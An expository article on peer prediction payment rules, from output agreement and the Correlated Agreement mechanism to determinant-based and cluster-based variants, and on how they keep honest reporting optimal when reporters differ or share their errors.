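# Peer prediction when reporters differ or share their errors

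## What is peer prediction, and what does it assume about reporters?

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for buying information that the buyer cannot check. For example, a teacher with thousands of students in an online course has them grade one another's essays, a platform pays workers to label images as acceptable or not, or a company asks people which of two answers they prefer. The buyer wants to pay more for careful and honest work but has no correct answer to compare each report with, either because finding one would take as much work as doing the job again or because none exists. Peer prediction instead pays each person according to how their answer relates to the answers of others. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005, and most theoretical work since then has attempted to fix its weaknesses.

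A *reporter* is a person or AI system that answers tasks for pay. A reporter's *signal* is what they privately observe or conclude about a task, and their *report* is what they submit, which may differ from the signal. A reporter's *peer* is the other reporter whose answer the rule uses to score them. A *strategy* is how a reporter turns signals into reports. Honest reporting is an *equilibrium* if no reporter gains by departing from it while everyone else stays honest.

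A good payment rule has to make it worthwhile for reporters to obtain a signal, which usually takes effort, as well as to report it honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, give the example of a worker who is supposed to look for objectionable images but declares them all clean without opening any.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, *output agreement*, pays a reporter whenever their report matches the peer's on the same task. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) describes it as a popular practical method. If a reporter sees signal x and reports y, their expected payment is the probability that an honest peer reports y, given x. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) derives this and concludes that honesty is the best response if the reporter's own signal is always the peer's most likely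 signal. It calls this condition "self-dominating", while *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) calls it "strong diagonalization".

Output agreement can reward lying when a reporter sees an unlikely signal. Suppose one post in ten violates a platform's rules, and two reporters each judge any post correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. One reporter judges a post to be a violation. Because most posts are fine, only about 31% of the posts this reporter judges to be violations really are. The other reporter will therefore call this post a violation with probability 0.38 and fine with probability 0.62. Under output agreement, the first reporter earns 0.38 on average by reporting honestly and 0.62 by lying.

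The reporter's signal was still informative, since it raised the chance that the peer would say "violation" from 26% to 38%. Under output agreement, the expected payment depends on the chance itself, which was low to begin with. A rule that paid for the increase would have favoured the honest report.

Reporters can also skip the work and all give one fixed answer. If everyone calls every post fine, every pair matches and everyone earns the maximum. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes the same objection to the original 2005 method, which rewards agreement on probabilities. Its example is referees who decline every draft and earn at least as much as honest referees would. This problem is hard to avoid with a single task. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005 that with two reporters, two possible signals and one task, any rule that asks only for the signal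 and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium in which reporters ignore their signals and earn more.

It is less clear whether real people find these equilibria. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites two experiments from 2014. It describes one, by Xi Alice Gao and others, as compelling evidence that the problem matters. The problem did not appear in the other experiment, which offered many more possible answers, making it harder for reporters to settle on the same one.

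### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh's way out was to use several tasks at once. Two reporters who always say "clean" agree on the same image, but they also agree on *different* images, where there is nothing for them to agree about. Two reporters who look at the images agree more often on the same image than on different ones. So the rule pays for agreement on a shared task and subtracts the agreement that the two reporters' overall habits would produce anyway. Dasgupta and Ghosh worked this out for yes/no questions. Shnayder and colleagues turned it into a general recipe, a *multi-task mechanism*:

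1. Each reporter answers at least two tasks. The two of them share at least one, and there are at least three tasks in all.
2. The mechanism picks a shared task as the *bonus task* and scores the pair of reports on it.
3. It picks two *penalty tasks*, one that the reporter answered and a different one that the peer answered, and scores that pair of reports in the same way.
4. Both reporters earn the bonus score minus the penalty score.

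If a reporter and a peer both answer tasks A, B and C, A can serve as the bonus task, and the penalty can use the reporter's report on B and the peer's report on C. They must not know which task plays which role.

The rest of the discussion uses an example in which the true answer to each task is yes or no with equal odds. Two reporters are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a shared task they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. On different tasks they agree half the time. If the rule scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, an honest pair expects 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per bonus task.

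It helps to break this number up by signal pair.

| Reporter's signal, peer's signal | Probability on the same task | Probability on different tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.34 | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| yes, no | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| no, yes | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| no, no | 0.34 | 0.25 | +0.09 |

The last column is what Shnayder and colleagues call the *Delta matrix*. For signals i and j,

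$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i, j) - P(i)\,P(j),$$

the probability that the two reporters see i and j on one task, minus the product of the separate probabilities. A positive entry means that seeing i makes it more likely than usual that the peer saw j. Every row and every column sums to zero, because adding up P(i, j) over all j gives P(i), and so does adding up P(i)P(j). The honest score of 0.18 is the sum of the two matching entries.

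Other strategies do worse against an honest peer. A reporter who always says yes matches the peer half the time on both shared and different tasks, and so earns 0. One who looks at half of the tasks and flips a coin on the others earns 0.09. One who looks carefully and then reports the opposite earns 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18. The units are arbitrary, so the buyer can multiply all these numbers by a constant large enough that the gain from looking outweighs the effort.

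Honest reporting now earns more in the rare-violation case too. A reporter who sees a violation and says so earns about +0.12 on average, which is the 0.38 probability that the peer also says "violation" minus the peer's overall 0.26 probability of saying it. Saying "fine" earns 0.62 minus 0.74, or −0.12.

The score depends on the peer's skill as well as the reporter's. The same 80% reporter averages only 0.06 against a peer who is right 60% of the time. The score also favors honest reporters only on average, so it takes many tasks to tell an honest reporter from someone who always says yes by their scores. On a single bonus task in the running example, the honest reporter gets +1 with probability 0.34, 0 with probability 0.50, and −1 with probability 0.16, while someone who always says yes gets +1 or −1 with probability 0.25 each.

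A mechanism can give the right incentives in expectation and still score individual graders unfairly. This matters in peer grading, where a student typically grades three to six submissions per assignment. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) used simulated students and real grading data to test whether the payments of various mechanisms reflect the quality of each grader's work. The mechanisms as proposed in the literature largely failed this test when compared with simple baselines, and the ones that measured quality best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting.

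### More than two answers, and the CA mechanism

With more than two possible signals, paying only for exact matches runs into trouble again. Take an invented essay-grading task with three grades and this Delta matrix:

| | Peer: weak | Peer: fair | Peer: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter: weak | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Reporter: fair | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Reporter: strong | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.11 |

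When one grader finds an essay weak, the other is slightly more likely than usual to find it fair. Honest graders who earn 1 for an exact match expect 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.18. If both instead write "weak" for every essay they find weak or fair, their reports contain less information, but they expect 0.22 because they also collect the two +0.02 entries.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that exact-match scoring is safe if seeing one signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. They also prove that this condition is necessary when the Delta matrix is symmetric. They checked the condition on 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 courses of a large online provider. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more.

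Their own rule, the *Correlated Agreement (CA) mechanism*, does not require exact matches. It uses the recipe above but scores a pair of reports 1 if its Delta entry is positive and 0 otherwise. This score is added on the bonus task and subtracted on the penalty tasks. In the essay example, "weak, fair" now counts as a match. Honest graders have an expected score of 0.22, the sum of all positive entries, and gain nothing by merging grades. For yes/no questions where the signals correlate positively, CA is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

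The designer needs to know only which entries are positive. If the designer doesn't know this, the mechanism can split the tasks into two halves and score each half using the signs estimated from reports on the other. The number of tasks needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of signals, so this version suits reporters who answer many tasks.

Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism *informed truthful* if no combination of strategies pays more than everyone reporting honestly, and any combination in which someone ignores their signal when reporting pays strictly less. They show that CA has this property for every signal distribution in their model.

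Honest reporters collect every positive Delta entry and none of the negative ones. Other strategies only change which entries are multiplied by 1 and which by 0, so none can do better. Suppose a reporter ignores the signal and always reports r. For any given peer signal j, the score is then the same whatever the reporter saw, so every entry in column j is multiplied by the same number. Each column sums to zero, so the total is zero whatever the peer does. Random reports that don't depend on the signal are a mixture of such fixed answers, so they also earn zero.

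Informed truthfulness allows ties. In the essay example, a grader who merges "weak" and "fair" earns exactly as much as an honest one, because the two grades have the same pattern of signs and CA scores them identically. About half of the 104 course questions had such grades. A stronger property, *strong truthfulness*, would rule out every tie except when all reporters relabel their signals in the same way. But Shnayder and colleagues construct signal distributions for which no multi-task mechanism of this type achieves it, even one given the exact Delta matrix.

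The tie between honest reporting and relabelling is even harder to remove. If both reporters in the running example swap yes and no, they still earn 0.18. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a large class of mechanisms can't pay strictly more for honesty than for an agreed relabelling if the designer doesn't know the signal distribution. Dasgupta and Ghosh regard the swap as unnatural and unlikely in practice, which seems right because it requires coordination and earns nobody more.

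There is also an equilibrium in which nobody looks at anything and everyone earns zero. Reporters would earn more if they were all honest, but none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a small chance of being scored against a trusted, honest reporter is enough to remove this equilibrium.

### The score as a measure of information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, use mutual information to explain why rules of this kind work. *Mutual information* measures how much one variable tells about another, and is zero when the two are independent. The best-known version, Claude Shannon's, is about 0.096 bits for the two reporters in the running example. All the versions that Kong and Schoenebeck recommend obey the *data-processing inequality*: transforming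 a variable X by relabelling or merging its values, adding noise, or doing anything else that uses only X can't increase its mutual information with Y.

A reporting strategy turns a signal into a report, and this step cannot add information about the peer's report. So if a mechanism pays each reporter the mutual information between their report and the peer's, honest reporting is optimal whatever the peer does, and misreporting by the peer cannot raise either payment. Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem is little more than this observation. The hard part is estimating the mutual information from reports alone.

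The CA score does this for the version of mutual information that adds up the absolute values of the Delta entries. In the running example, that sum is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. Since the entries sum to zero, the positive ones make up half of this total, or 0.18, which is what honest reporters earn. Likewise, the absolute values for the essays sum to 0.44 and honest graders earn 0.22. Kong and Schoenebeck prove this link for Dasgupta and Ghosh's yes/no rule, and the argument carries over to CA. When reporters are dishonest, the score is at most half of the mutual information between their reports. The reporter who flips every answer earns −0.18, even though flipped answers are as informative as honest ones.

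Kong and Schoenebeck also propose paying each reporter the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, computed from the observed frequencies of report pairs. With unlimited tasks, honest reporting is then optimal whatever strategy the peer uses, which is not true under CA. But a reporter who alone flips every report earns as much as an honest one.

### Four assumptions

These guarantees rest on different assumptions, and people often run them together.

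| Result | Equal signal distributions | Conditional independence | Interchangeable tasks | Strategies use only one's own signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement: honesty is an equilibrium | no, but every reporter's signals must be self-dominating | no | no | yes |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh: honesty is the best-paid equilibrium | no, but everyone must be right more than half the time | yes | yes | yes |
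| Shnayder and colleagues: CA is informed truthful | yes, or at least the same Delta signs for every pair | no | yes | yes |
| Kong and Schoenebeck: paying mutual information makes honesty optimal | no | no | yes, and unlimited in number | yes |

*Equal signal distributions* means that swapping two reporters would leave the statistics unchanged. CA relies on this assumption because it scores every pair with the same table of signs. Shnayder and colleagues note that reporters may differ in accuracy as long as the signs are the same for every pair. If the signs differ, as they might between a harsh and a lenient grader, a single table will score some pairs incorrectly.

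*Conditional independence* means that once you know the true answer, learning one reporter's signal doesn't help you predict another's. The 0.68 in the running example depends on it, and so does Dasgupta and Ghosh's model. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) lists other mechanisms that need it, including a 2018 rule by Kong and Schoenebeck for eliciting forecasts. The CA proof doesn't assume it and involves only the joint distribution of signals, not the true answer. So CA guarantees that reporters gain nothing by misstating what they saw, but it pays them as much for a shared mistake as for a shared correct answer.

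*Interchangeable tasks* means that reporters can't tell one task from another before looking at them, and that each reporter gets them in a separate random order. Without this, the penalty tasks don't provide a valid baseline for the bonus task. If both reporters received the same numbered list and agreed to say yes on odd numbers and no on even ones, they would match on every shared task and on about half of the different ones. They would earn about 0.50 without doing any work, nearly three times the 0.18 they would earn by reporting honestly. Random ordering prevents this, since one reporter's task 7 may be another's task 31. It also lets the theory treat each reporter as following one strategy throughout, because varying the strategy from task to task has the same expected pay as using the average strategy.

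According to Zheng and colleagues, the multi-task literature always assumes that *a report depends only on the reporter's own signal for that task*. This rules out messages between reporters, and Dasgupta and Ghosh add that reporters must not know who their peers are. The data-processing inequality also needs this assumption, because it covers only reports made from the signal and nothing else that bears on the peer's answer. A student who grades essays by their length violates the assumption. Shnayder and colleagues raise this case and can show only that students have no incentive to use this shortcut when the intended signal gives a higher CA score than the best the shortcut could earn. The mechanism does not guarantee this condition, which depends on the tasks and on what else reporters can see.

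## Can payments stay truthful when reporters see different signals?

The original CA mechanism, by Shnayder and colleagues, scores every pair of reporters with the same table of signs. That works if everyone sees the tasks in roughly the same way, but often they don't. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) describes three student graders in an online course: one who is accurate, one who gives only the top and bottom grades, and one who marks good essays down and bad ones up. It also cites judgements that depend on a person's community, such as whether a headline is offensive, and a citizen-science project whose volunteers fell into five groups by how they classified images of possible supernovae.

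A payment rule that ignores differences between reporters can make honest reporters lose money. Suppose members of the same community agree about headlines as often as the two reporters in the running example, and members of two different communities disagree just as often. An honest reporter then expects to earn 0.18 with a peer from the same community and −0.18 with a peer from the other. If 60% of peers come from the other community, an honest reporter loses 0.036 on average, while one who reports the opposite of what they think earns 0.036.

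### Why no rule can give strict incentives blindly

Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, model reporters who evaluate many similar objects. Reporters may form their signals in different ways, and each has a private belief about how the others do so. The paper proves that a payment rule with no information about these differences or beliefs cannot make honesty a strict equilibrium if the rule is *minimal*, meaning that it collects only signals. In a strict equilibrium, any reporter who alone departed from honesty would lose money.

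Two reporters with opposite beliefs show why. One is mainstream and thinks that others usually see what she sees. The other knows that his taste runs against the majority and thinks that others usually see the opposite. With the running example's numbers, she expects a peer to say "yes" with probability 0.68 when she sees "yes", and he expects the same when he sees "no". The payment depends only on reports, so any given answer has the same expected payment for both. If "yes" is strictly better for her, it is strictly better for him too, even though his truthful answer is "no".

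Different signals and unknown beliefs cause the problem only in combination. When all reporters form their signals in the same way, Radanovic and Faltings construct a minimal rule that makes honesty strictly best even though beliefs are private. Dasgupta and Ghosh allow signals to differ, but they assume that everyone is right more than half the time, which rules out the contrarian.

Another way to keep payments truthful is to give each reporter many tasks. If the same two people answer many of the same tasks, the rule can use their reports to estimate whether they tend to agree or disagree, and pay that pair accordingly. The contrarian and his mainstream peer will give opposite answers on about 68% of their shared tasks. A CA table learned from those reports will have its positive entries at "yes, no" and "no, yes", and both will earn 0.18 for honest work. Neither has to know the pattern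 in advance, because honesty is a best response under any pattern the rule might find.

The drawback is that honest reporting is not strictly best. If the contrarian flips all his answers, the learned table flips as well, and he still earns 0.18. Honest reporting therefore ties with consistent relabelling, which is compatible with the theorem. A non-minimal rule from Radanovic and Faltings allows the same tie. It asks each reporter for an answer and a prediction of what others will answer, and it penalises a reporter who attaches very different predictions to the same answer. The rule rewards any consistent labelling, but Radanovic and Faltings, like Dasgupta and Ghosh, expect people to use the honest one in practice.

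### Two answers are easy, three or more are not

Dasgupta and Ghosh's yes/no rule handles most differences between reporters without learning anything about them. The rows and columns of a Delta matrix sum to zero, so a two-by-two Delta matrix contains only one free number, d, with d on the diagonal and −d elsewhere. If errors are independent given the true answer, this number for reporters p and q is

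$$d = \pi(1-\pi)\,(h_p - f_p)\,(h_q - f_q),$$

where π is the share of tasks whose true answer is yes, h is the probability that a reporter sees yes when the truth is yes, and f is the probability that they see yes when the truth is no. As long as both reporters see yes more often on true yeses than on true nos, d is positive and paying for matches is right.

For example, suppose half of all essays deserve a pass. A harsh grader passes 60% of the good essays and 10% of the bad ones, and a lenient grader passes 95% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Then d = 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.056, and the honest pair earns twice that, about 0.11. Agarwal and colleagues likewise expect the yes/no rule to work under most reasonable kinds of difference. It fails for the contrarian, who passes good essays less often than bad ones (h < f).

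With three possible signals, the Delta matrix has four free numbers, and with four signals it has nine. Different pairs of reporters can then have different sign patterns even if nobody is a contrarian. For example, suppose essays deserve A, B, C or D equally often. An accurate grader always sees the right grade. An extreme grader sees A when the essay deserves A or B, and D when it deserves C or D. Two accurate graders have positive Delta entries only where their grades match exactly, so under a single table built from such pairs, reporters are paid only for exact matches.

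Suppose we use that table to score an accurate grader against an extreme peer. If she is honest, they match on the half of the essays that deserve A or D, and they would match a quarter of the time on different essays, so her expected score is the difference, 0.25. If she exaggerates, turning each B into an A and each C into a D, they always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones, so she expects 0.50. Against an accurate peer, she expects 0.75 if she is honest and 0.25 if she exaggerates. Exaggerating therefore pays more than honesty once more than two-thirds of her peers are extreme, and her reports then contain only half of her information about the essays.

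### A separate table for each pair

The natural repair is to run CA with a separate Delta matrix for each pair of reporters, built from the joint distribution of their signals. In the example, the table for an accurate and an extreme grader counts "B, A" and "C, D" as matches. The accurate grader now has an expected payment of 0.50 for being honest and can't raise it by misreporting.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this pairwise CA is informed truthful, with nearly the same proof as for ordinary CA. The most a pair can earn with any strategies is the sum of the positive entries in its own matrix, and honest reporters earn that amount. This holds for each possible peer, so it also holds for the average over peers.

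The upper limit applies to any table of zeros and ones, including a different table that the mechanism learns because reporters misreport. No such table pays them more than the honest total, so they can gain from this only through the mechanism's error in estimating the correct table from honest reports.

This rule pays for information, whether or not the reports are correct. A reporter who is always wrong on yes/no questions is as valuable to an accurate peer as one who is always right. Each reporter must also believe that everyone else is equally likely to be their peer. If extreme graders could tell from their assignments that the mechanism would compare them mostly with one type of grader, they could agree on a strategy that pays more than honesty. Agarwal and colleagues suggest anonymising the essays to prevent this.

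But learning the tables takes many reports. Estimating the joint probabilities of n signals for one pair, to within a total error of γ, takes on the order of n²/γ² shared tasks. With five grades and a total error of 0.1, that is about 2,500 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. A class of 1,000 students contains 499,500 pairs, and according to Agarwal and colleagues, the number of reports needed to learn all their tables grows with the square of the number of reporters. If all the students graded the same essays, one batch would be enough for every pair, but each student would have to grade thousands of essays instead of three to six. Agarwal and colleagues instead sort the reporters into a few clusters and learn one table for each pair of clusters.

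### Paying by determinants

In 2020, Yuqing Kong found a way to avoid learning the tables. Her mechanism uses the *determinant*, a single number computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. It is zero if one row is a multiple of another or, in larger tables, a combination of the others. The mechanism relies on the fact that the determinant of a product of tables is the product of their determinants.

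Let U be the table of joint probabilities of two reporters' signals. Write each reporter's strategy as a table too, F for one and G for the other, where row i lists the probabilities of each possible report after signal i. The joint distribution of the reports is then FᵀUG, where Fᵀ is F with rows and columns swapped, and

$$\det(F^{\mathsf T} U G) = \det F \cdot \det U \cdot \det G.$$

The probabilities in each row of a strategy table sum to one, so the table's determinant lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 or −1 only if the strategy is honest or a pure relabelling. Any other strategy therefore moves the determinant of the reports closer to zero.

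In the running example, det U is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, which equals the diagonal entry of the Delta matrix. If a reporter always says yes, the two rows of their strategy table are identical and its determinant is 0. The determinant is 0.5 if they look at half of the tasks and flip a coin on the others, and −1 if they reverse every answer.

The mechanism computes the payment as follows:

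1. Split the tasks that two reporters share into two batches.
2. In each batch, count how often each pair of reports occurs, which gives two tables of counts, M₁ and M₂.
3. Pay the reporter det M₁ × det M₂, and add up these payments over the reporter's peers.

The expected determinant of a table of counts is the determinant of the reports' joint distribution times a constant that depends only on the number of tasks. The two batches are independent, so the expected payment is a positive constant times (det F · det U · det G)². Squaring removes the sign of the product, which the designer may not know. Two batches are necessary because squaring the determinant of a single batch would also reward random noise.

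Whatever the peer does, a reporter's strategy affects the payment only through (det F)², so no strategy pays more than honesty. This holds however different the two reporters are, provided det U isn't zero. A table of counts always has determinant zero when there are fewer tasks than signals, so each batch needs at least as many tasks as signals. With two batches, that means at least four shared tasks for yes/no questions and ten for five grades.

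The determinant mechanism pays an accurate grader and an extreme grader nothing on average, no matter how well they work, while pairwise CA pays them 0.50. The extreme grader never sees B or C, so their joint table has two empty columns and its determinant is zero. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, say that requiring a nonzero determinant is a stronger condition than their own method needs. They add that the determinant mechanism works only if all reporters choose from the same finite set of answers.

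The payments are also very noisy. With yes/no questions and the minimum of four tasks, the honest pair in the running example receives 0 about 92% of the time, +1 about 5.6% of the time and −1 about 2.4% of the time, for an average of 0.032. With five equally common grades, two graders who are each right 80% of the time and the minimum of ten tasks, the payment differs from zero only about 3 times in 100,000. More tasks help, but few student graders have many tasks in common. Burrell and Schoenebeck remark that an A with 80% probability and an F with 20% is not the same as a B, which is a strong objection here.

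Schoenebeck and Yu's *pairing mechanism* learns a scoring function that distinguishes pairs of reports on the same task from pairs on different tasks. Reporters have no reason to sabotage the learning, because a badly learned function can only pay them less than the ideal one would. The mechanism guarantees truthfulness only approximately, and the number of tasks it needs grows with the accuracy required but not with the number of signals. The signals can even be continuous, as when drivers report how long their commute took.

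### One reporter predicts another

The methods described so far all need many similar tasks. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, need only one task and three reporters because they ask one of the reporters for a prediction. In their example, three friends watch a political debate and judge it by different standards: one by description and argument, another by argument and presentation, and the third by description and presentation.

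The friends take three roles. The *target* and the *source* each say who won. The *expert* predicts the target's answer before and after learning what the source said. Each prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the target's actual answer. Under this scoring rule, stating one's true belief is best.

The mechanism has two versions, and the expert's pay is the same in both. In one version, the source earns the score of the second prediction minus three times the score of the first, and the target earns nothing. The source can't influence the first prediction, so its best course is to report honestly, which makes the second prediction as accurate as possible. In the other version, the target earns the second score minus the first, and the source's pay depends only on the first prediction. The mechanism assigns the source and target roles at random, so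 both have a reason to be honest.

It isn't obvious that the target should tell the truth, since the payment depends on how well someone else predicted the target's report. Let a, b and c be the signals of the expert, target and source. An honest target earns

$$\log\frac{P(b \mid a,c)}{P(b \mid a)} = \log\frac{P(c \mid a,b)}{P(c \mid a)}.$$

The right-hand side is what the target would earn if the report were used to predict the *source*, and the true signal is the best information for that prediction. This symmetry is special to the logarithm. Schoenebeck and Yu give a case where the Brier score, a common alternative based on squared probabilities, pays the target 0.0878 for honesty and 0.0990 for misreporting one signal.

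The running example now has a third reporter, who is also right 80% of the time. An expert who sees yes initially predicts that the target will say yes with probability 0.68, and raises this to about 0.76 if the source says yes. In that case, with base-2 logarithms, the target earns about 0.17 for saying yes and loses about 0.44 for saying no. Averaged over what the other two might see, a target who sees yes expects to earn about 0.05 by saying yes and lose about 0.17 by saying no.

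The reporters must share a correct picture of how their three signals relate, including who is harsh and who is a contrarian, but the mechanism doesn't need this information. The three reporters can have different standards and even different sets of possible signals, because the expert's prediction takes those differences into account. The impossibility result doesn't apply, since the rule collects a prediction as well as signals and the reporters hold a common belief. The expert can also allow for facts about an individual case, such as a paper's unpopular topic, which a table learned across all papers cannot do.

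For the payments to work, the source's signal must tell the expert something new about the target's signal. Copies that always give the same output violate this condition. A more everyday difficulty is that people have to state probabilities. Shnayder and colleagues consider people notoriously bad at this, which is partly why they preferred minimal rules. Schoenebeck and Yu make the task easier by asking the expert only for the probability that the target gives one particular answer, in a single round without waiting for the source.

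### When tasks have different usual answers

Tasks can differ even when reporters are alike. A maps platform might ask whether a restaurant is noisy, whether it serves wine and whether a wheelchair user can get in, and each question has its own usual answer. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) shows that CA can then reward people for answering without looking, because penalty tasks drawn from questions with other usual answers give the wrong baseline for the bonus task. In its three-task example, honest reporters average about −0.08, while a reporter who always says no averages about +0.15 against an honest peer.

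Mandal and colleagues repair the mechanism by changing its baseline. For a bonus task b, they replace the product P(i)P(j) in the Delta matrix with the average of that product over the pairs of other tasks from which the penalty could come. The mechanism scores reports by the signs of the new matrix's entries, and it is informed truthful if the matrix for every bonus task is symmetric and has no zero entries. In simulations based on user reports from a maps platform, they found that its incentives were much better than those of earlier mechanisms.

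The proof assumes that reporters use the same strategy on every type of question, and Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a real restriction. It is a serious one, because a reporter who varies their strategy by question type can expect a higher payment than an honest one. Suppose half of the questions usually get a yes and half usually get a no. On a question that usually gets a yes, each honest reporter says yes 90% of the time, and two honest reporters both say yes 85% of the time. With many tasks, the new baseline for "yes, yes" is 0.25, and the mechanism rewards only that pair of answers on such a question. Honest reporters therefore expect 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, while someone who gives the usual answer to each question without looking expects 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 from an honest peer.

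Drawing the penalty tasks from the same type of question as the bonus task would remove this advantage, since the usual answer would then match equally often on both. But reporters would have to answer several questions of each type, whereas people on the maps platform answer different questions about one place, and the data contained around 20,885 types.

### When reporters see more than they can say

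A grader's impression of an essay is much finer than the "high" or "low" they must report, so two graders who both say "high" may have formed quite different impressions. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* examines how this affects incentives. In its main example, a grader's impression is the essay's quality plus the grader's own noise, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The teacher announces a bar, and graders are supposed to say "high" if their impression is above it.

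Under output agreement, only a bar at exactly 0, the average, is an equilibrium. If the bar is at 0.1, a grader whose impression is 0.11 has only about a 0.48 chance that the peer's impression is above the bar, so "low" pays better. Graders just above the bar therefore switch to "low", which raises the bar to perhaps 0.13. The same reasoning then applies to graders just above 0.13, and the bar keeps rising until everyone says "low" about everything. The usual two-signal analysis does not show this because it averages over all graders above the bar, whose average expected chance of agreeing with a peer is 64%.

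Subtracting the baseline, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, prevents the collapse, but the teacher can no longer choose the bar. Suppose the teacher sets it at 1, which about 24% of impressions exceed. A grader whose impression is 0.9 should say "low", but sees a 33% chance that the peer's impression is above the bar, so "high" earns about +0.09 on average and "low" about −0.09. Every grader with an impression between roughly 0.27 and 1 prefers "high". The bar drifts down and settles at 0, whatever the teacher announced.

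The same pattern appears in the determinant mechanism and in the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a rule from 2012 that also asks for predictions. For all of these, most of the equilibria that exist in theory with two signals disappear with finer ones. In many cases a single informative bar remains, and its position depends on how impressions are distributed. CA with more than two answers has similar limits. The paper proposes collecting more detailed answers than the buyer needs. Graders choose among low, medium and high under CA, and the designer then converts these answers to two. Adjusting CA's parameters then gives the designer a wider choice of stable bars, at least when impressions follow a normal distribution.

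## How does clustering reporters by their signals work?

CA with a separate Delta matrix for each pair of reporters keeps honesty optimal when reporters differ, but learning all those matrices takes too many reports. Agarwal and colleagues assume that reporters come in a limited number of types, so a few matrices can replace all the pairwise ones. For example, if accurate graders relate to extreme graders in much the same way whichever two people you pick, the mechanism has to learn that relation only once. Their mechanism, CAHU, needs a grouping of the reporters and an estimated Delta matrix for each pair of groups.

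### One table for each pair of clusters

The *cluster Delta matrix* of two clusters G and H is the average Delta matrix over all pairs with one reporter from each:

$$\Delta_{G,H} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|H|}\sum_{p\in G,\; q\in H}\Delta_{p,q}.$$

For a cluster paired with itself, the average covers all pairs of different members. The distance between two Delta matrices is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The *clustering error* is the largest distance between any pair of reporters' own matrix and the matrix for their clusters.

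Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with four reporters who answer yes/no questions, so a single number d again describes each Delta matrix. Reporters 1 and 2 form one cluster, and reporters 3 and 4 form the other.

| Pair of reporters | d for the pair | d for their clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 3 and 4 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
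| 1 and 4 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Members of a cluster tend to agree with each other and to disagree with the other cluster. The cluster matrices are exact for the first two pairs. For the other four pairs, each of the matrix's four entries is off by 0.05, so the clustering error is 0.2.

CAHU pays a reporter as CA does, using a random peer who also answered the bonus task, but it takes its table of signs from the matrix for the two reporters' clusters. When reporter 1 has reporter 3 as a peer, the table counts "yes, no" and "no, yes" as matches. An honest reporter 1 expects a payment of 0.30 with reporter 2 or 3 and 0.10 with reporter 4, which averages to about 0.233. The other three reporters have the same average.

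### How much a reporter can gain by lying

CAHU has a second source of error, because it has to estimate the cluster matrices. The *learning error* is the largest distance between an estimated cluster matrix and the true one. The main theorem bounds the gain from lying by the sum of the two errors. Whatever strategies the reporters choose, none of them can expect to earn more than

$$\text{honest pay} + \text{clustering error} + \text{learning error}.$$

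The theorem also implies that ignoring one's signal pays strictly less than honesty if every reporter's honest pay under exact pairwise tables is greater than the sum of the two errors.

As under pairwise CA, the maximum a pair can earn is the sum of the positive entries in its own Delta matrix. The proof shows that honest reporters earn nearly that much under CAHU. They lose only at entries where the cluster table has the wrong sign, and the loss at each one is the size of the pair's true entry. An estimate with the wrong sign is off by at least that amount, so the total loss is at most the distance between the estimated table and the pair's own matrix. That distance is at most the clustering error plus the learning error. Reports that ignore the signal earn zero, as under CA, so honest reporters do strictly better as long as their loss is smaller than the maximum.

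In the four-reporter example, honest pay is 0.233 and the clustering error is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees a strict incentive only if the learning error is below about 0.033. In the 2017 conference version, Agarwal and colleagues required only that honest pay exceed the clustering error. The 2020 version added the learning error to this condition, which is necessary for the proof because a large enough learning error could eliminate the 0.033 margin.

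The bound is very loose here, though. All the cluster tables have the same signs as the pairs' own matrices, so CAHU pays these four the same as pairwise CA would, and they gain nothing by lying. An estimate of the cross-cluster table would change a payment only if it moved d from −0.10 to zero or above, which takes a learning error of at least 0.4. Clustering is harmless as long as it groups reporters whose correlations with others have the same signs, even if the strengths differ a lot. The bound is loose because the theorem must also cover clusters in which the signs differ.

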